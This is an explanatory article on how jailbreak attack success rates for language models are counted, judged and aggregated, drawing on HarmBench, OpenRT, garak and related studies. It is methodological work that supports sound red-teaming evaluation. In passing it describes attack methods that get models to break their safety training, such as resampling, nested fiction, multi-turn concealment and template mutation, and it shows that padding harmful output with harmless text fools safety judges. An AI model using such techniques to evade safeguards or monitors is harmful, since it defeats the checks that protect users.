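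Later results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the 83% is too high. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The classifier from Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A stricter judge based on the model Qwen3 counted 50%, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. The classifier evidently counts many poor responses as successes, and each extra attempt adds another chance of this error. Temperature 2.0 probably makes this worse, since responses become less coherent as the temperature rises.

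When Nguyen and colleagues collected only one response per request, none of the three judges found any successes, so even 42% is a large increase. A person who kept asking, with ordinary settings and no jailbreak, would eventually have got a harmful answer to many of these requests. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes such answers unlikely but does not rule them out.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting an any-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that it clearly beats resampling. They also propose Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt, as a harder baseline. Nguyen and colleagues would report results for the unmodified requests twice, once with a single attempt and once with the attack's full budget and settings. The difference between these two baselines is the effect of repetition, and any further increase under the attack is the effect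 of changing the prompt. In a comparison of models, this shows whether one is more vulnerable to the technique or just less consistent in its refusals.

### One field, several quantities

An attack library can return all these quantities under the same field name. In garak's *Reporting* guide, a sample result covers five prompts with five responses each, and every prompt succeeds exactly once. The share of successful responses is 20%. The share of prompts with at least one success, which garak calls hit@5, is 100%. If a prompt had to succeed on all five attempts to count, the rate would be zero.

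Inspect can report any of these three numbers as "accuracy" if the tester's scorer marks a successful attack as correct. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* guide, the result depends on the "reducer", the rule that combines repeated runs of one sample. The default reducer takes the average, and others take the maximum or estimate the chance that all k runs succeed. Inspect records which reducer produced each score, but someone who copies only the accuracy into a table comparing models loses that information.

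Other tools use different counting units. Microsoft's PyRIT gives each attack one outcome (success, failure or undetermined) based on whether it achieved its objective. A long conversation with several retries therefore counts once, and testers have to decide whether to include undetermined outcomes in the total. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a commercial scanner that runs each attack prompt several times but counts it once, even if it succeeds repeatedly.

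Researchers also use notation inconsistently. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, define ASR(k) as the share of prompts that a judge labels harmful on all k evaluations, so their rate falls as k grows. It fell by 12 to 24 percentage points between k = 1 and k = 10. The drop disappeared when they removed the judge's randomness, so it came from inconsistent verdicts rather than unreliable attacks. "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues use it for success by any attempt on a request, while another paper uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all requests.

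### What a log has to contain

A reader needs fairly detailed records to convert one of these rates into another. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A sufficient log has an entry for every attempt, including failures, with the request, the attempt's place in the sequence, the model's settings, the exact prompt, the full response and the verdict. It also includes the rule for stopping the attack. If a log of Generation Exploitation kept only the response the scoring model selected, a reader could not recover the one-attempt rate from it.

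For independent attempts under the same settings, two numbers per request are enough: the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, c. The any-of-K rate for that request, for any K up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n, and C(n − c, K) is the number of those choices that contain no success. A request that succeeded once in ten attempts has an any-of-5 rate of 50%. The rate for the whole test is the average over all requests. garak uses this estimator for hit@k and logs every attempt, so a reader can recompute the rate for a smaller k.

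The repeated-attempt formula cannot reliably predict results for more attempts than were made. A request that failed 100 times might still succeed within 1,000, but the formula would give it no chance because its observed success rate is zero. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Predictions from observed rates were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for their best method based on the Beta distribution.

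The order of attempts matters in many attacks, because they stop at the first success or use each refusal to plan the next attempt. A reader can still calculate the share of requests that succeeded within any number of attempts up to the limit. Promptfoo recommends publishing the median and 95th percentile of attempts needed for a success, along with the cost.

### When attackers can retry

An any-of-K rate is the right measure when a real attacker could make K attempts and would need only one to work. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer is in that position. The garak guide similarly argues against averaging over responses, because the average makes a jailbreak that works on one reply in five look mild even though it works. Promptfoo also accepts any-of-K as a realistic threat model and objects only to comparing it with a one-attempt rate.

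Other attackers get fewer chances. A chatbot's operator may block an account after several refusals, and an assistant may only once read an email that contains hidden instructions. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will receive a harmful response to a single question also needs the one-attempt rate.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy with a password, which either works or doesn't, but harder with technical instructions that the attacker is not competent to check. Generation Exploitation used the scoring model to pick out successes, and this worked almost as well as using the judge. But Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so a real attacker might choose less well.

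When attackers can retry but must pay for each attempt, cost may be more informative than a fixed number of attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs ten cents and works 1% of the time, a success costs ten dollars on average. Irregular recommends this measure for cyberattacks in which the attacker can target many systems, retry without consequences and profit from an occasional success.

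A tester comparing models should use the same K for all of them and preferably report the rate at several values of K, as some developers now do for attacks on AI agents. If the curves for two models cross, which one is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

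## Test requests and judges of success

Even if testers count attempts in the same way, the requests or the judge can spoil a comparison. Testers typically apply the same well-known dataset and judge to every target.

### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues compared jailbreak methods using 160 requests they wrote, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that large AI providers forbid. Many of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak. When sent once and unmodified, the requests succeeded 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, and success rates in a few categories, including adult content, reached 80% to 94%. Either the models had almost no safeguards or the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many of them, such as a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works, don't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

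They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Most of the ten ask whether the model "can" or "could" do something and give no candidate or cause, so a model may reasonably say yes and ask for details. Llama 3 did this with several. When asked for persuasive phone scripts, it wrote a bland template with blanks for the caller's name and the office sought. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

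Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They also object to comparing rates between categories, because nobody has checked whether, for example, the requests about crime are as difficult as those about adult content.

### Different developers, different rules

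Developers don't all forbid the same things. Beyer and colleagues argue that no universal definition of harm exists, so a jailbreak test can only measure how hard it is to make a model break its own developer's rules. If a dataset includes requests that one developer allows and another forbids, the first developer's model will look less safe for doing what it was designed to do.

Suppose two developers forbid the same 90 of 100 test requests, and an attack succeeds on 20% of these with either model. Developer A allows the other ten, and its model answers them all. Developer B forbids them, and the attack succeeds on two. If every answered request counts as a success, the success rates are 28% for A and 20% for B, although both models follow their developers' rules equally well.

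AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Beyer and colleagues recommend restricting datasets to content that most or all developers consider harmful, and they praise StrongREJECT, a dataset and judge whose creators first compiled the rules of several developers. This restriction is sensible for comparing how well models resist attack. But a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils may want to know which model breaks the school's own standard less often. Differences in developers' policies affect that result, so the school should keep the ten disputed requests.

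Testers also can't distinguish a well-protected model from one that refuses nearly everything if they use only harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore want them to also report refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Some datasets of such questions have the opposite flaw to Chu and colleagues' set. They include requests that a developer might well want refused, such as one for a phishing-like email from a user who claims to want to learn the warning signs.

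### What judges count as success

Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whichever judge they use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

The team then tested how much the choice of judge matters by applying eight judges to the same 2,080 responses. These came from two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using every request in AdvBench. One judge checked only for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG by hand and found nearly equal success rates of 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3.

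Attack success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed by no more than one percentage point under six of the judges. HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The first result suggests that Llama 3 is safer and the second suggests that Llama 2 is, but only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

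The two judges made different errors. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which checks only the response, flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned the bombs or weapons in the request.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal in another study. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

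### How judge errors change a success rate

Two error rates determine how far a measured rate will be from the true one. Suppose that a tester makes one attempt per request. With probability α, the response is a real success by the true criterion s, and the judge recognises it with a probability called the true positive rate (TPR). With probability 1 − α, the attack has failed, and the judge wrongly counts it as a success with a probability called the false positive rate (FPR). Adding these two ways of getting a verdict of success gives the expected value of the measured rate:

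E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the measured rate equals α on average. With an FPR of 5%, a model that never gives a harmful response appears to fail 5% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that equal accuracy isn't enough. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two targets (α = 0.5), and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46, which the following error rates produce:

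| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Second target | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

The judge counts attacks as successful more readily on the first target than on the second, and this alone creates a gap of 14 points. If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) were the same for both targets, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. It would be too small, but the models would still rank in the right order.

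Overall accuracy can also hide errors that all go in one direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, but all five of its mistakes were false positives.

Beyer and colleagues found a published comparison whose result depended on the judge. OpenAI researchers had tested the company's o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the automated judge had counted 87.5% of o1's responses as safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a highly significant difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated judge had undercounted safe responses from both models, but more so for Claude.

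### Errors over many attempts

False positives matter more when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. By the repeated-attempt formula, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed responses, with independent errors, would count an attack as successful on about 63% of the goals where all 100 attempts failed. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would do so on about 39%. If the judge's false positive rate differs by half a percentage point between two models, their measured success rates on such goals can therefore differ by 24 points.

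The judge's errors on the same request are probably not independent, because a model tends to give similar responses and the judge tends to treat them alike. That would lower both figures. Even so, Beyer and colleagues say that anyone reporting an attack with many attempts should account for the judge's false positive rate and, where possible, check flagged responses by hand.

They also compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's smaller one, on 5,269,564 responses. The responses came from ten attacks on 25 models, using HarmBench's 300 requests that don't concern copyright. An attack succeeded on a request if the judge flagged any response. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge could affect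 rankings. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

The comparison shows that switching judges can change how models and attacks rank, even when everything else stays the same. It had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate, and some of the disagreement between judges reflects different definitions of success.

### Judges against human labels

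*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies human labels for responses produced under attack. The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench to test five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG, a GCG variant that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, PAIR, Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and repeated sampling of the unmodified request. StrongREJECT's judge screened the output, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses it flagged as harmful.

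They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. Instructions that would not work in practice still counted if the model was trying to comply. Even by this fairly generous standard, only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful, and 5,205 were not. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the scores confirms that harmless responses were the majority.)

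The team next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses. Half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%. The errors also depended on the combination. On responses to unmodified requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

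Every harmless response in the set had already fooled StrongREJECT's judge, and easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly excluded, so these results don't show that judges guess at random in ordinary use. The study also can't be used to estimate how much harm the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had rated safe. Still, when a test counts any flagged response as a success, false positives can raise the score. In one example from the paper, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

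Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The team therefore proposes two datasets:

- ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%, compared with 57% on the full set (53% according to a figure caption).
- JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly, for testing new judges.

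ReliableBench makes measurement easier but less valid, because the team chose the requests for how easy they are to judge, not for how well they represent the harms a tester cares about. Subtle propaganda, which the paper gives as an example of harm that is hard to recognise, is more likely to drop out than explicit violence. The 70% is probably also somewhat too high, since the team selected the requests using the same labels.

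Judges can also make the opposite mistake. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in different styles without changing their meaning. A person who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows the judges' percentage error rates before and after the model rewrote the responses as stories.

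| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The 24-point increase for HarmBench's classifier represents only 12 of 50 harmful responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the effect could be large. If half of a model's responses were harmful, the measured success rate would be 55% with the original error rates and 39% with the error rates for stories. A model that tends to write in a narrative style would look safer, and an attack that uses fiction would look weaker.

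Eiras and colleagues also tried to fool the judges. When they placed harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, classified every harmful one as safe.

### Are automated judges good enough?

Most researchers use automated judges because human labels are slow and expensive. Beyer and colleagues criticize these judges but also present the case for them. Language is ambiguous, no rule will cover every case, and researchers keep building judges that come closer to human opinion. Automated judging is also the only practical way to assess millions of responses.

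The best judges come close to human annotators on more ordinary responses. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports a test on 404 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. Judges based on GPT and Llama 3 models agreed with the majority label nearly 90% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with it 94% to 96% of the time. The annotators had an advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only responses that had already fooled a judge, which helps explain why its results look so different.

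Large differences can show up even when a judge makes many errors. The second attack in the study by Wan and colleagues alters a model's internal activity to remove its tendency to refuse. All eight judges rated it more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 points. Any of these judges would have been accurate enough to identify the stronger attack, but not to choose between two nearly tied models. Comparisons of leading models often involve much smaller gaps, such as the five points between GPT-5 and Gemini under the strongest attack that He and colleagues tried.

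### Standardising judges and correcting their errors

JudgeZoo, a companion to *AdversariaLLM* that also works on its own, provides 13 published judges through one interface. Some are trained classifiers and others are prompts for a general-purpose model. JudgeZoo reproduces the set-up from each judge's original paper and warns testers if they depart from it, for example by using a different underlying model.

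JudgeZoo removes a source of confusion, because small choices about a judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Wan and colleagues had one judge rate responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. But JudgeZoo can't make a judge equally accurate on every target.

Correcting a judge's errors requires human labels. A tester has people label a sample of responses, estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from it, and rearranges the formula:

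Corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack that works through long conversations, reports the figures needed to correct for its judge's errors. On 279 human-labelled responses, the judge correctly flagged 104 of 122 violations (a TPR of 85.2%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 acceptable responses (an FPR of 9.6%). Correcting for these error rates changes a measured success rate of 15% to 7%, and one of 80% to 93%. A rate of 40% hardly changes, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

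The correction is uncertain because the error rates are estimated from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. By their variance formula, the uncertainty from the 279 labels alone puts a margin of about six percentage points either way on the corrected 7%. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever type of response reduces the uncertainty most. For a model that rarely fails, that is usually harmless responses, because the FPR contributes most to the uncertainty.

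A tester can't safely estimate a judge's error rates on one model and apply them to another. In the example of the two equally vulnerable targets, applying the first target's error rates to both would give corrected rates of 50% and 27%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case with biology exam questions where shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better of two models was worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each target and each attack.

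Labelling only the responses that the judge has flagged takes less work. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses up to 100 labels per attack method to estimate, for each pair of attack and target, the share p of flagged responses that are really harmful. The repeated-attempt formula then gives the chance that at least one of a request's flagged responses is harmful, and the average over all requests is the corrected success rate. With p = 0.2, one flagged response counts as 20% of a success and ten count as 89%. For one target, people labelled all 65 flagged responses, and the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%. The method does not count harmful responses that the judge missed, and it assumes that p is the same for every request and that errors are independent.

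Human labels also depend on a definition of success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attack as successful even if the instructions it produced wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. They also note that an annotator who can check code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Labels from different studies are therefore not interchangeable, and a tester should use one written standard for all the models in a comparison.

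Beyer and colleagues consider it manageable to check about 100 responses for a new attack or defence. At that rate, comparing two models under two attacks would take 400 labels. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models, which would take 30,000 labels, more than four times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected.

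## Ranking models with HarmBench, OpenRT and garak

Once a judge has scored every response, the tester has a success rate for each combination of attack and model. Ranking the models requires a single number for each, so someone has to decide which attacks to include, how much each one counts, and whether to report an average, a maximum or something in between. Most published rankings use a plain average, which gives every attack the same weight.

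### HarmBench's table

*HarmBench*, published in February 2024, found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap between the attacks they compared. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, 24 of them open and nine closed. Every model generated up to 512 tokens per response, always using the most probable next token. The text models received 400 requests: 200 standard ones, 100 with a background story and 100 for copyrighted text.

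Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Success rates were similar within a model family but differed greatly between families. Within families, models with 70 billion parameters were no more robust than models with 7 billion, which suggests that training affects robustness more than size does.

An average success rate can hide differences between attacks, as it does for R2D2, the model that HarmBench's developers trained to resist GCG. The figures are success rates in per cent on all 400 requests.

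| Attack | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| PAIR | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| Average of all 16 text conditions | 18.9 | 8.4 |

GCG succeeds about one-sixth as often against R2D2 as against Llama 2, while PAIR and TAP succeed five to six and a half times as often. Llama 2 looks more robust on average, but R2D2's average depends heavily on which attacks HarmBench included. Seven of the 16 conditions are attacks that optimise tokens, and three of those are versions of GCG. The average attack success rate against R2D2 is 2.7% on these seven conditions and 31.4% on the other nine.

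Missing results also distort averages. HarmBench could not run white-box attacks on closed models, so it has GPT-4 results for only eight of the 16 conditions. On those eight, GPT-4 averages about 28.5% and R2D2 averages 27.8%, so the two models are practically level. R2D2 looks clearly safer if GPT-4's average is compared with R2D2's average over all 16 conditions, which is 18.9%.

The mix of requests also affects the result. GCG succeeded on 90% of standard requests to Vicuna 7B and 36% of those to Llama 2 70B, but on copyright requests the rates were 2% and 10%. HarmBench's developers suspect that attacks for copyrighted text succeed less often on smaller models because those models can't reproduce the texts. If so, a test made up mostly of copyright requests would make Vicuna look more resistant to attack than it is.

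Some models also comply without any attack. SOLAR 10.7B complied with 61.3% of unmodified requests and 61.2% of those with human-written jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks did not raise its compliance rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, deals with this by pairing each success rate with the rate for unmodified requests. It also warns that many attacks have adjustable settings, so a single rate may describe only one version of an attack.

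### OpenRT's averages

*OpenRT* (January 2026) applied the same approach to 20 then-recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the helper model for every attack that needed one. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

OpenRT gives an overall average success rate of 49.14%. Model averages range from 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2, at 22.94%, is the only other model below 30%.

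The library contains 37 attacks, but no model was tested with all of them. Two need white-box access, and the tests were all black-box. The ten models that accept images were tested with the other 35 attacks, and the ten text-only models with 26. This difference has little effect on the results, though it could have caused the same problem as HarmBench's missing results. If each model's average is calculated over only the 26 shared attacks, no average moves by more than about three points, and only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places.

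Attack success rates vary much more across attacks on the same model than across most models. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded on 40.9% of requests on average, but the rate was 1.5% for RedQueen, which spreads a concealed request over several turns, and 90.5% for X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the conversation together. Two other attacks reached 100%. DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, never succeeded against MiniMax-M2, while PAIR succeeded on 90% of requests.

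### Are interactive attacks stronger?

The OpenRT paper concludes that adaptive, multi-turn and multi-agent attacks now dominate, and that static, single-turn templates are increasingly ineffective. The strongest attacks in its tables support the first claim. Of the 26 attacks tested on all 20 models, the five with the highest average success rates are EvoSynth (98.7%), X-Teaming (89.3%), AutoDAN-R (87.3%), Mousetrap (79.2%) and PAIR (75.5%). All except Mousetrap, which hides a request inside layers of logic, use feedback to search for a better attack.

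As a group, however, the multi-turn attacks did no better than the simpler ones. OpenRT's seven multi-turn attacks had an average success rate of 46.7% across the 20 models, compared with 48.1% for the eight single-turn attacks in its linguistic and encoding category, such as ciphers, code and translation. EvoSynth and X-Teaming raise the multi-turn average, while RedQueen and another attack, CoA, lower it, succeeding on only 9% and 13% of requests. Using multiple turns evidently helps when the search is good, but it doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

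The difference between the groups also depends on the model. The table gives average success rates in per cent for five of the 20.

| Model | Eight single-turn disguises | Seven multi-turn attacks | All attacks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 22.5 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 77.3 | 39.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 50.8 | 72.1 |

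The claim that template attacks are becoming less effective holds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and, except for Mousetrap, for GPT-5.2. It does not hold for DeepSeek-R1, which failed far more often under the single-turn disguises. Hunyuan-A13B looks about as robust as GPT-5.2 on those disguises but is the most vulnerable of the five models to multi-turn attacks. It therefore ranks above DeepSeek-R1 in robustness on the single-turn disguises and below it on the multi-turn attacks.

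### How fair is OpenRT's comparison?

OpenRT keeps the requests, the judge and the helper model the same, which removes several of the problems that make results from separate papers hard to compare. Its developers say that this common framework ensures fair comparisons across attacks and models, but it doesn't give attacks the same budget. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates jailbreak templates, used 9.44 million tokens and 9,705 calls. ICA, which places examples of compliance before the request, used fewer than 200,000 tokens. GPTFuzzer still succeeded on fewer requests, 11% compared with ICA's 14%, but nobody knows how well ICA would have done with nearly fifty times as many tokens.

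Unequal budgets distort a ranking of attacks more than a ranking of models, because every model faces the same attacks with the same budgets. For models, failed runs may be a bigger concern. OpenRT records a crashed attack as unsuccessful, and some of its results look odd. For example, ActorAttack, a multi-turn method, succeeded on 0.5% of requests to Mistral Large 3, while two other attacks on that model reached 97% and three reached 100%. The table doesn't show whether Mistral Large 3 resists this method or many of the runs crashed.

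The choice of helper may also matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote attack prompts against itself as well as the other 19 models, and it ranked as the most vulnerable. It might be unusually good at writing prompts that it will accept, but DeepSeek-R1 has almost the same average, so this is at most a partial explanation. A second run with a different helper would show whether the helper affects the ranking.

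Seven of OpenRT's ten authors also wrote the paper that introduced EvoSynth, the strongest attack in the comparison. They presumably knew more about configuring EvoSynth than about configuring the 36 other methods. This problem is common in research and is no sign of bad faith, but it means that a shared interface does not guarantee that researchers use every attack equally well.

### Averages and worst cases

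The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking even when every measurement is correct. In a hypothetical case, template attacks succeed 10% of the time against model A and 40% against model B, while multi-turn attacks succeed 80% of the time against model A and 40% against model B.

| How the tester combines the results | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine template attacks and one multi-turn attack | 17% | 40% | A |
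| Average of five of each | 45% | 40% | B |
| Highest rate for any attack | 80% | 40% | B |

If w is the share of multi-turn attacks in the suite, model A's average is 10 + 70w per cent, which passes model B's 40% when w exceeds about 43%. Library developers rarely choose that share with a particular threat in mind. It usually depends on which attacks researchers have published and how easy they were to add.

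An average over attacks is meaningful only if there is a reason for its weights. A company that had logged real attacks on its chatbot could weight each type by how often it occurs. Equal weights would represent an attacker who picks a method from the library at random, which few attackers do.

The highest rate is more relevant if an attacker can try several methods and keep the best, but in OpenRT it clearly separates only one model from the rest. EvoSynth succeeded on every request to 18 of the 20 models, so those 18 tie at 100%. GPT-5.2 has a highest rate of 99%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of 75%. The highest rates do still show that a capable attacker can defeat the other 19 models.

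Chance also inflates the maximum success rate across attacks. Suppose 35 attacks all have a true success rate of 50% and a tester tries each on 200 requests. If the errors are independent, the highest observed rate will be about 57% on average. A model tested with more attacks will thus tend to have a higher maximum even if the extra attacks are no stronger.

A third method counts a request as broken if any attack in the suite succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does for images. To calculate the share of broken requests, a tester needs the result for each request, which a table of percentages leaves out. In the example, with the nine template attacks and one multi-turn attack, the share is at least 80% for model A. For model B it could be 40%, if all ten attacks succeed on the same requests, or 100%, if they succeed on different ones, so B could rank below A after all.

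### Scores relative to other models

garak takes a different approach by grading a target partly against other models. According to garak's *Calibration* guide, its developers test a reference group of models and record the average pass rate for each pair of probe and detector. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the target withstands, or one minus the attack success rate. A target's Z-score is then

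Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) / standard deviation of their pass rates

If the reference models pass 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, a target that passes 80% of the time scores +1. Scores between −0.125 and +0.125 count as "competitive" and should cover the middle tenth of models.

The reference models should be recent and include some with up to 10 billion parameters, some with 11 to 99 billion, and some with 100 billion or more. No provider may supply more than two. The developers prefer open models because these are easier to test. They also set a minimum standard deviation so that the formula does not divide by zero when all the reference models score the same on a probe.

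Garak's Z-scores separate hard probes from weak models, but a model can get an excellent Z-score on a probe that it usually fails if the reference models fail even more often. Converting Z-scores to percentiles also assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped, which garak's developers check with a statistical test. Jailbreak results can have a quite different shape. In OpenRT, ICA succeeded on at most 14% of requests to each of six models and at least 95% of requests to each of seven others. The average across all 20 models was about 55%, but few models had success rates near it, so a Z-score near zero would not mean that a model was typical.

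garak also sorts its probes by importance. Tier 1 contains probes on which a low pass rate or a low Z-score may be a problem. In Tier 2, mainly a low Z-score is a concern. Tier 3 covers probes that matter only for some uses, and Tier 9 holds duplicates, outdated probes and probes that aren't adversarial. A probe generally moves up if it reveals a security risk, if the set-up that would make the weakness exploitable is common, or if it tests resistance to adversarial prompts. The developers' examples put a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks in Tier 1, tests for repeating memorised text in Tier 2 and encoding attacks generally in Tier 3. They don't count rude or offensive output as a security failure in itself, so someone choosing a chatbot for a school might want different tiers.

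### garak's aggregate score

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* guide explains how the tool turns these results into one number from 1.0 to 5.0, where higher is better:

1. For each pair of probe and detector, garak grades the pass rate from 1 (awful) to 5 (great) and gives the Z-score a separate grade on the same scale.
2. It keeps the lower of the two grades.
3. It groups these grades by tier and drops everything below Tier 2.
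4. It calculates the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two tiers. For n grades, this is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals.
5. It averages the two results, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2.
6. It rounds the answer to one decimal place.

The second step makes the score depend on other models. If a target passes a probe 90% of the time, while the reference models average 97% with a standard deviation of three points, the target's Z-score is −2.3. Since garak gives Z-scores below −0.125 a grade of 1 or 2, the target can get at most a 2 despite its good pass rate.

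The harmonic mean penalises uneven results. A target with Tier 1 grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one with four 4s, but its harmonic mean is 2.5 rather than 4.0. If both have a Tier 2 mean of 3.0, the first target's one serious failure leaves it a full point behind, with a final score of (2 × 2.5 + 3.0) / 3 = 2.7 compared with (2 × 4.0 + 3.0) / 3 = 3.7.

This is a reasonable compromise between an average and a worst case, but the score still depends on the mix of probes. The example of models A and B shows this if success rates of 10%, 40% and 80% earn grades of 4, 3 and 2, and Z-scores are ignored. With nine template attacks and one multi-turn attack in a single tier, the harmonic mean is 3.6 for A and 3.0 for B. With five of each, A falls to 2.7 and B stays at 3.0, so the order reverses, as it did with the plain average.

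garak's developers are unusually blunt about the limits of their own number. They call it a rough estimate for people who absolutely must have a single figure, and say that relying on it in place of the full results is a security risk. Scores also change between versions of garak, by design. An unchanged target with unchanged settings will most likely score worse on a newer version. The developers therefore allow comparisons only between runs that used the same version and configuration. The tool prints a checksum with each score, and two scores with different checksums are definitely not comparable.

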